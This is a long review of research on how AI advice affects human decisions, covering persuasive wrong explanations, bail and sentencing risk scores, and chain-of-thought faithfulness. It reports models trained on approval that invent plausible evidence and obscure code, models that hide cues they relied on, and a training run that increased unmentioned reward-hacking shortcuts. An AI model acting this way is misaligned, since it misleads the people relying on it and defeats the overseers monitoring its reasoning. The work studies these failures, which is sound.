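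For the question-answering model, the researchers tried ratings from a public website where users compare chatbots and ratings from careful evaluations made without a time limit. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests in each problem's test set. This imitated the students, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

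| Task and source of approval | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | All judgments that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, chatbot users | 9.4 | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Questions, careful evaluators | 6.0 | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The training barely changed how often the models were right. The evaluators did not become lazier either. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs.

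After training, the question-answering model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The earlier version had sometimes started by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which readers noticed. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so the students stopped trying to follow the logic and relied on tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version's program.

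Like a judge who convicts when guilt is only 50% likely, a student who runs two or three easy tests sets a standard low enough for wrong programs to meet. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. So the harm came from the gap between approval and correctness, and a reward that narrowed the gap reduced the harm.

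The experiment is old, and its models were tiny by current standards. Three minutes is also too short to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (perhaps 3,700 words), so it tested what people believe when they can check only a little, as is often the case for judges with long files. Developers have since relied more on rewards that a program can compute, such as whether a proof checks or a program runs correctly. These should narrow the gap in mathematics and programming, but no program can compute whether a criminal sentence is fair or a witness credible, so training on such questions still depends on somebody's opinion of the output.

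### Explanations for wrong answers

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) studied explanations that argue for the wrong answer. In their experiment, 589 people rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict, and could then revise their ratings. About half the participants saw only the verdict, and the rest also saw a short explanation by GPT-3, an early language model. About half of the verdicts were wrong.

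A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Scoring well on a test of reflective thinking gave no significant protection. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were, if anything, more likely to believe a false one after reading a deceptive explanation.

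Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, and suggest that novelty and emotional content may be the reason. The difference may also come from measuring how much people changed their ratings, because people who already lean towards the truth have less room to change when the AI's advice matches their view. The comparison between wrong verdicts with and without explanations does not have this problem, so it is the better evidence.

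The logic of the explanations made some difference. When the stated facts would not have established the verdict even if true, people believed false headlines 0.35 points less, but there was no significant effect on belief in true headlines. Readers can notice a gap in an argument just by reading it, but they have to check other sources to discover that a premise is invented.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reported an earlier version of the study, with 1,192 participants and a set of trivia statements as well as headlines. It gives "the black box in a plane is black" as an example of a true statement and labels an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange, so this item is mislabelled. The error does not undermine the results for headlines, but it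 is a reason to put less weight on those for trivia.

Explanations can also raise confidence even when nobody intends to deceive. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate how likely it was that a language model's answers were right, given only its explanations. The questions were either multiple-choice, on school and professional subjects, or short trivia. Across random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, participants were more confident in the right one about 59% or 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, ranked the right answer higher 75% to 78% of the time.

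The researchers then varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. People were most confident after long explanations (medians of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), less confident after short ones (24 to 34 words), and least confident when they saw only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the long explanations (54%) than with the single sentence (57%).

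People did trust answers less when the model said it was not sure, and when Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, people's confidence tracked accuracy more closely. Human advisers give such cues without meaning to. In the interviews for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a consultant surgeon said that one can usually detect a junior doctor's error, for instance from "the uncertainty in their voice". The surgeon feared that a junior doctor might not feel able to question a confident AI, and 17 of the 22 professionals raised similar worries. The interviews did not measure how often this happens.

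### Clinicians and biased advice

Professional training protects people from persuasive but wrong advice less than one might hope. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that 457 clinicians took part, and that half of them saw an explanation with each AI prediction, in the form of an image highlighting what the model had relied on.

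The clinicians were 73% accurate unaided, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety. Healthcare Dive reports that a standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when they also saw explanations. The researchers deliberately biased some of the other models. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that the biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points and that the explanations did not reduce the harm.

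These explanations were not deceptive, because they openly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan. A clinician who understood the picture had good reason to distrust the prediction, but still had to make the diagnosis unaided. These explanations had little effect either way, while the ones that Danry and colleagues tested made a wrong verdict more believable.

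### More claims, fewer of them true

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position before and after the conversation. The researchers then used a language model, which they had compared with professional fact-checkers, to fact-check 466,769 claims the models had made.

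The most effective of eight persuasion strategies was to supply many facts and a lot of evidence. It was 27% more persuasive than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible, and it beat storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. It also made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this strategy, compared with 78% under the others. The researchers also estimated which combinations of model, training and prompt were most persuasive, and 29.7% of the claims from those combinations were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

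The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, since a model that has to produce 25 facts in one conversation seems to run out of good ones. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. After accounting for the total number of claims, they found no sign that inaccurate ones made the models more persuasive.

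In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with people who argue professionally or competitively. These included 56 elite competitive debaters, who had helped to choose the issues and had been paid to research them for about eight hours. The models still shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters. The models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

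The listeners were poor at spotting errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and listeners felt they had learned as much from the inaccurate ones.

Unlike these participants, a judge has documents, usually has lawyers on both sides, and can take longer than the quarter of an hour that a typical conversation lasted. Most political questions also have no right answer, so a change of opinion was not necessarily a mistake. But a decision-maker needs to tell true claims from false ones, and the experiment measured that ability fairly directly. It also gives a practical reason to limit an adviser to a few claims. Thirty-seven claims take far longer to check than three, and if the number of claims is what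 persuades, a judge who reads all thirty-seven without checking may be worse off than one who reads the best three and looks them up.

The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later. This is reassuring for elections that are months away, but less so for a judgment signed the same day.

### Good advice also has to persuade

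An adviser that is right but unconvincing does little good. If a person follows right and wrong advice equally often, with probability *s*, the earlier formula for the adviser's accuracy *a* and the person's accuracy *h* reduces to:

team accuracy = sa + (1 − s)h

More persuasive advice raises *s*, which moves team accuracy towards the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser is right 90% of the time and the person 75%, raising *s* from 50% to 90% lifts team accuracy from 82.5% to 88.5%. If the adviser is right only 60% of the time, the same change lowers team accuracy from 67.5% to 61.5%. Persuasion therefore helps only when the adviser is more accurate than the person. AI systems have improved a great deal since most of these experiments.

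People do lose accuracy by rejecting advice. In the multiple-choice part of the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. The participants knew little about the subjects, so this result doesn't show how experts would do. The next section covers a better test, judges who override risk scores.

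In medicine, explanations have sometimes increased the benefit of good advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better decisions with explained advice, but all the advice in that study was correct, so people who simply agreed with it would have done just as well. Where experts already accept good predictions, explanations may add little. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations brought it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

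Accuracy and persuasiveness can also vary separately. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained some models to imitate conversations that had changed people's minds. The share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points, while persuasiveness stayed about the same. The tradeoff between the two is therefore not fixed, but developers who want an adviser to be both convincing and right have to measure its accuracy.

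Advice may not improve decisions even when it accurately conveys how reliable it is. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, when the wording of the explanations matched the model's internal probability, participants became better at telling which answers were doubtful, but their own answers were no more accurate. They knew when to distrust the model but had no better answer to use instead, whereas a judge who doubts an AI's reading of a contract can at least go back to the contract.

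## Risk scores and lists of factors

In many American courts, judges deciding on bail or a sentence see a numerical score, produced by software, for how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. It comes with hardly any prose that could persuade them. Some scores come with a list of the facts behind them, and a few with the full rule for combining those facts. Researchers have studied these scores in real courtrooms, whereas most of the experiments described so far used recruited participants answering set questions.

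### Two scores

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is for people the police have just arrested. Its developers drew on about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions, according to *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. Arizona Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) lists its nine factors: age at arrest, whether the current offence is violent, whether another charge was pending, prior misdemeanour convictions, prior felony convictions, prior violent convictions, failures to appear in court in the past two years, older failures to appear, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. The PSA does not use race or gender.

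Developers can decide how much each factor should count by fitting a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of an outcome. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that the PSA's developers appear to have done this and then rounded the results to whole numbers, so that scoring only requires adding up points.

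The PSA gives one score from 1 to 6 for missing court, another for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. APPR, the project that supports courts in using the tool, requires in its *PSA Requirements* (2022) that each report show the person's result on all nine factors and keep the three scores separate. Staff must use software to calculate the scores, to avoid human error. Each jurisdiction has its own table for turning the scores into a recommendation, such as release without payment or cash bail, so the same scores can lead to different recommendations in different counties.

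COMPAS is a commercial product of Northpointe, now called Equivant, which designed it to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders. It uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate three risks from one to ten, each shown as a bar: pretrial misconduct, any new offence and a new violent offence. The company treats the formula's weights as a trade secret. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that researchers who tried to reconstruct the method found something close to a weighted sum, so the formula may not be much more complicated than the PSA's.

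### State v. Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the trial judge received a report with a COMPAS chart that showed high risk on all three bars. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. Loomis appealed, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in July 2016 (*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, FindLaw).

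Loomis argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he could not verify the score without knowing how COMPAS weighed the factors. *Criminal Law Recent Case* (2017), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, points out that the judge did not know this either. The defense's expert witness testified that the judge could not even tell whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

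The supreme court answered that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his past, including 12 earlier arrests, and he could have corrected any that were wrong. He could also have argued that other information showed the scores were inaccurate. He could therefore challenge the inputs but not the weights the program gave them. If the program gave far too many points for an old arrest, Loomis could have confirmed that the arrest took place without discovering the error.

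The supreme court allowed the score largely because it concluded that the trial judge had given it little or no weight, so the ruling left open whether the score was accurate. After Loomis challenged his sentence, the judge had said it would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. Neither Loomis nor the supreme court had any way to test that statement.

For future cases, the court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. A score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, and the judge must give reasons for the sentence that don't depend on the score. But a judge may consider a score when looking for low-risk offenders to divert from prison, which comes close to deciding whom to imprison.

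The court also required a written warning with every COMPAS report that goes to a sentencing judge. The warning must state that the company has kept the weights secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups but cannot single out a high-risk individual, and that some studies have asked whether they rate too many minority offenders as high risk. It must also state that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that such tools need constant monitoring, and that COMPAS was not developed for sentencing.

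These warnings are sensible, but they are the same for every defendant, so they may lead a judge to trust all the scores less without helping her find the wrong ones. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the supreme court did not understand COMPAS well enough. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and had received few answers. The court had also refused, over her dissent, to accept a brief from Northpointe.

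### What a judge can check in a list of factors

Suppose, to take a much simpler score than either of these, that each prior conviction counts for 2 points and a pending charge for 1. Defendants in this court have 1.5 prior convictions on average, and 40% have a pending charge, so the average score is 2 × 1.5 + 0.4 = 3.4. A defendant with three prior convictions and a pending charge scores 7. One way to explain the 7 is to start from the average and show how much each factor adds:

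contribution = points × (this defendant's value − the average value)

| Factor | Points | This defendant | Average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior convictions | 2 each | 3 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Pending charge | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The contributions add up to 3.6, and 3.4 + 3.6 = 7. A list like this is called a factor attribution, and it is exact when the score is additive.

The judge can check the inputs against court records and redo the sum, which is worth doing because criminal records contain mistakes. If one of the convictions belongs to somebody else with the same name, the score falls to 5. But the contributions depend on the comparison group. In a court where defendants have three prior convictions on average, the same man's convictions would contribute nothing, although his score would still be 7. The warning in Wisconsin about a national sample concerns a similar problem.

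The judge cannot check whether this man will reoffend. Even if she knew that 40 of every 100 people with a score of 7 get arrested again, she could not tell from the list of factors whether he is one of the 40. The list explains the score well, but she can use it to verify only the facts and the arithmetic, so by Fok and Weld's standard it should do little to improve her decision.

### Complicated models and readable ones

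Some models have no list of points to publish. Pennsylvania's parole board used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no other advanced machine-learning tool in use for assessing the risk of crime. For such models, developers can calculate attributions after the model makes a prediction. Two popular methods are LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, and SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017.

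LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the case and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily, and presents the weights as the explanation. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It starts from a baseline prediction, adds the defendant's factors one at a time, and records how far each one moves the prediction. Since the order can matter, it averages over all possible orders. For the additive score above, with the average as its baseline, SHAP gives the contributions in the table.

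With other models, the same kind of list can mislead. Suppose a program adds 4 points only if a defendant is both under 23 and facing a pending charge. SHAP compares such a defendant with an older one who has no pending charge, and considers the two differences in each order. If age is considered first, it adds nothing and the pending charge then adds 4. If the charge is considered first, it adds nothing and age then adds 4. SHAP reports the averages, 2 points for each. If the prosecutor dropped the pending charge, the score would fall by 4, but a judge might reasonably conclude from the list that it would fall by 2.

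The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that courts should not use models that need this kind of explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she points out that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equal to the model, so nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some cases, and the user doesn't know which. She also argues that readable models can be as accurate as others when the inputs are well-defined facts such as ages and conviction counts. One of her examples is a short list of if-then rules, based on age, sex and prior offences, that predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS.

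The evidence from criminal justice mostly supports her on accuracy. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that comparisons between machine learning and older statistical methods have had mixed results, possibly because a handful of facts about a defendant contains few complicated patterns.

However, a readable model does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output. But they were no better at following it when that would have helped them, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information to take in. The PSA is about as readable as a risk score can be, and the trials described below found no improvement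 in outcomes either. These trials compared the PSA with no score, so a readable score may still be better than an equally accurate secret one. Publishing the formula also lets researchers and defence lawyers look for faults in it, which is useful even if judges never read it.

### How well the scores predict

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of a risk score. If fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a program that always predicts "no" is right more than 95% of the time. Researchers usually report the AUC, or area under the curve, instead. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who later reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

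Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Given one person who had the predicted outcome and one who didn't, the tools would give the first a higher risk score 64% to 73% of the time. For sentencing tools, studies of more than 500 people found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75. These values are better than chance (0.5), but any cutoff would still misclassify many people.

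The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. A tool might give some defendants a 20% risk and others a 60% risk, when 10% and 30% of them actually reoffend. Halving every estimate would correct the tool without changing its AUC. Without that correction, a judge who detains people with a stated risk above 50% would detain a group in which only 30% reoffend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few validation studies report calibration. A score of 5 out of 6 is not a probability, so the judge has to supply one or find out how often people with that score reoffend.

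The third Wisconsin warning, about minority offenders, concerns errors that a list of factors does not show either. *Loomis* cites an analysis of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, which found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe disputed the analysis. Part of the disagreement is about which kind of equality matters. In this invented example, the "high risk" label is equally reliable in both groups and catches the same share of reoffenders:

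| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high risk | 60 | 24 |
| Rated high risk and reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

In each group, two-thirds of the people rated high risk reoffend, and the tool rates 80% of reoffenders high risk. Yet people who would not have reoffended are four times as likely to be rated high risk in group A as in group B. When reoffending rates differ between groups, no imperfect tool can make all of these measures equal. The reoffending rates are also uncertain, because most studies count arrests or convictions, which depend partly on where the police look. Missed court dates are a more reliable outcome to study.

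A tool that ranks people well in one place may do badly in another. In Fulton County, Georgia, people with higher PSA scores were significantly more likely to miss court or get arrested again, according to a validation summary from APPR. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the rate of missed court dates hardly rose with the score.

### What happened in Dane County

The first randomised trial of a risk score in court also took place in Dane County. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioners who decide on bail there received the PSA in about half of first hearings. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that a court employee numbered the cases in order of arrival, which made it essentially random which ones came with a score. The commissioner could accept, change or ignore the recommendation.

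The PSA had a modest effect on decisions. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, a summary of the final results, give the example of defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest. Commissioners released 45% of them without payment when they saw the score and 58% when they did not. But outcomes did not improve, with new criminal activity in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it, and no significant change in missed court dates, violent offences, days in jail or racial disparities.

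An earlier analysis covered 1,891 cases, around 40% of the total. Nobody can observe what a person who got cash bail would have done without it. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) could still compare decisions with and without the PSA because cases were randomly assigned. Suppose each group has 100 people, with the same unknown number who would reoffend if released without payment. If 12 of those released reoffend in one group and 10 in the other, the judge in the second group must have required bail from two more of the would-be reoffenders, whatever their total number.

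By this method, the PSA did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong. The judge made the decision the PSA recommended in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and in 75.5% after seeing it. Most of the agreement would therefore have happened anyway, and the PSA added only about one case in 18. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who received the PSA followed it 70% of the time, but that is the rate of agreement when the judge had not seen it.

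When the PSA and the commissioners disagreed, the PSA was usually harsher. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that following it in every case would have led to more unnecessary cash bail without significantly reducing the number of people wrongly released without payment. The commissioners may therefore have been right to resist it. The language model Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts, though it is now an old model.

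Griffin and colleagues offer two likely reasons for the lack of any benefit. One is that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County. The other is that the choice of bail made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would have misbehaved if released without payment but not if they had to post a small cash bail, so even perfect predictions would not help much with that choice.

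*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) develops this second point. A risk score estimates what a defendant will do if released, but the judge also needs to know what cash bail would change. Two defendants may both be likely to reoffend after release, while bail would stop only one of them. The paper proposes scores that account for what a defendant would do under each decision, along with the downsides of each decision. Such scores would fit the judge's choice better, but they would be harder to check, because nobody sees what the same defendant does under both decisions.

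Their data come from a second trial, with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges decided on bail from documents alone, without hearing from either side. The judges were much harsher than the PSA. In 52.7% of the cases decided without the score, the judge required cash bail although the PSA would have recommended release. This happened in 46.1% of the cases where the judge saw the score. These figures imply that judges who received a recommendation to release someone still overrode it about 72% of the time, while judges who had not seen the recommendation disagreed with it 80% of the time.

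### Virginia, and why judges override

After Virginia abolished parole in the 1990s, it adopted risk scores at sentencing to offset longer terms for violent offenders by sending fewer nonviolent offenders to prison, according to *Assessing Risk*. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared nonviolent offenders just below the cutoff for a recommendation against prison or jail with those just above it. The two groups were almost equally risky, but those below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So judges did pay attention to the scores, though fewer than half of the offenders with such a recommendation avoided incarceration.

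The overall incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders stayed the same, because lower-risk people got shorter sentences and higher-risk people got longer ones. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if these changes had matched punishment to risk more accurately. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

One reason was age. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so they score high, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. The scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that following every recommendation would have raised it by 15 points. In the published version (2024), they conclude that strict compliance would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

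Not all these overrides are failures to recognise good advice. A judge may agree that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think that he deserves a shorter sentence. In a well-known simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, an algorithm that chose which defendants to release before trial cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. Some of the judges' apparent mistakes that it corrected may likewise have been decisions with a different aim. But judges also make real errors. In the same data, they released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%.

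A score can also change a decision without giving the judge new information. Virginia introduced a separate score for sex offenders that could only lead to recommendations for longer sentences, yet their sentences became shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from blame if someone they treated leniently committed another crime. The economist Albright likewise found that bail recommendations can affect decisions by changing judges' incentives. Judges also applied the recommendations unevenly, and recommendations for leniency widened the gap between black and white defendants with identical scores.

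Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the research as a whole that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. They cite a meta-analysis of 22 studies that found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. They see no evidence that judges rely too much on the scores. In the experiments with written explanations, by contrast, people readily accepted wrong answers.

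Whether overriding helps depends on the judge. In a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, which the review describes, some judges did better than the algorithm. They were less likely to release people whose case files described aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misbehavior. A list of factors might help a judge by showing which facts the score already includes. She could then avoid counting a criminal record twice, and override the score only for relevant facts that it leaves out. None of these trials tested whether judges use the list this way.

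## Written reasons from a language model

A judge could instead give a chatbot the facts behind a risk score. The chatbot might recommend cash bail and give a page of reasons, such as two missed court dates, a pending charge and no fixed address. Nothing guarantees that these reasons describe how it reached its recommendation, even though they look far more like a human expert's advice than a number does. When a risk score comes with a list of factors, their contributions at least add up to the score.

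### Reasons before and after the answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes each token from all the text so far. So if a judge asks for a one-word answer and then for the reasons, the reasons cannot have caused the answer. The model writes reasons that fit the question and the answer already given, and it can do this even when the answer is wrong.

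If a language model writes its reasons before its answer, it can use them as working, much as a person writes down the steps of a long division. Researchers call this working a chain of thought. It often makes answers more accurate, and developers now train "reasoning models" to write a lot of it before they answer. Even so, the model may have been going to give the same answer from the start. Users often see only a summary of the working, followed by an answer with its own explanation.

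In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its small language model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum, another worked out the last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

That explanation is unfaithful because it does not report what caused the answer. It still fully justifies the answer, since anyone can follow the steps and confirm that the sum is 95. The invented program that matched Masina's payments by amount had the opposite fault, because it accurately described an unreliable method. A careful reader can notice that reasons do not support an answer, but cannot tell from reading alone that they did not cause it.

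In the experiment mentioned earlier, from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. They varied whether the model's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it listed sources. Both sources and visible contradictions in the explanations helped people resist wrong answers. For example, a model might say that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then give population figures that put the share at about half. A reader who knows nothing about Brazil can still see that something is wrong.

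Such contradictions are accidents, though, and will probably become rarer as models improve. Training on approval removed some of them in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

### The hint test

Researchers test whether a model's stated reasons caused its answer by changing something in the question and checking how the model responds. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical version. The researchers ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer, say B. They pick one of the other options at random, say D, and ask again with this line before the question: "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D." If the model does not switch to D, they exclude the question. If it does, they check whether the model mentions the professor in its reasoning.

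Suppose the model switches to the suggested answer on 200 of 1,000 questions and mentions the professor in its reasoning for 50 of those 200. Its faithfulness score is then 25%. But models don't always give the same answer twice, so some of the switches would have happened without the line about the professor. If that is true of 30 switches, none of which mention the professor, the line caused 170 switches and the score is 29%.

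*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) made the test well known by applying it to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. Some prompts included an answer suggested by the user, and others began with worked examples in which the right option was always A. These cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on 13 reasoning tasks. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers that had followed a cue, and only one mentioned the cue.

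Both models are now outdated, and neither was a reasoning model. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with six kinds of cue. One cue placed the answer in data attached to the question, and another was a message saying that someone had obtained the answer without authorisation. When a cue changed the answer, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the cue was longer on average than reasoning that included it, so the models were not leaving it out to save space. They also mentioned cues less often on harder questions, where a reader would need the information most.

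Later results vary a lot with the kind of cue. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews several of them. In one study, three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable non-reasoning models, though the only cues tested were users' suggestions. In another, Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, and it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2%. A single faithfulness score therefore means little. If the pattern carried over to legal work, a judge would usually hear about a misleading suggestion in the file, but would rarely learn that the model had taken a correct answer from one party's brief instead of working it out.

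Researchers also disagree about what the test measures. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The professor's opinion might lead a model to examine option D more closely and find a real argument for it. That argument would have caused the switch, so the written reasoning would be incomplete but not false. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) relays a broader objection by Parcalabescu and Frank that such tests show whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works inside.

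Another way to check written reasoning is to alter it and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) did this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake. If the answer stayed the same, the model had probably not relied on the altered part. Replacing the reasoning with a row of full stops gave no gain in accuracy over answering directly, so the benefit of reasoning does not come just from the extra computing time. Reasoning was less faithful on easier versions of addition problems, and often in larger models than in smaller ones, presumably because a capable model can do an easy problem without any working.

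In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that when a cue was too complicated to use without working, models nearly always wrote the working out. The written reasoning may therefore be a fairly good guide to how a model handled a long calculation or a chain of statutory definitions. It may be less likely to reveal a prejudice about a defendant's name, which requires no working.

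### What training does to the reasoning

Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a solution that scores highly without doing the task properly, such as a program that detects the tests and prints the expected results.

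In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes figures showing that the model's wording related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the run. Anyone who judged the model by its wording would have thought the problem had more than halved, but the features of its solutions that usually go with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those features, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

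In a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use this episode to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

This policy protects the working, but a judge mostly reads the explanation in the final answer, and developers train final answers on people's approval. The reasons in a memo to a judge have therefore been under pressure similar to the kind Google tries to keep away from the working.

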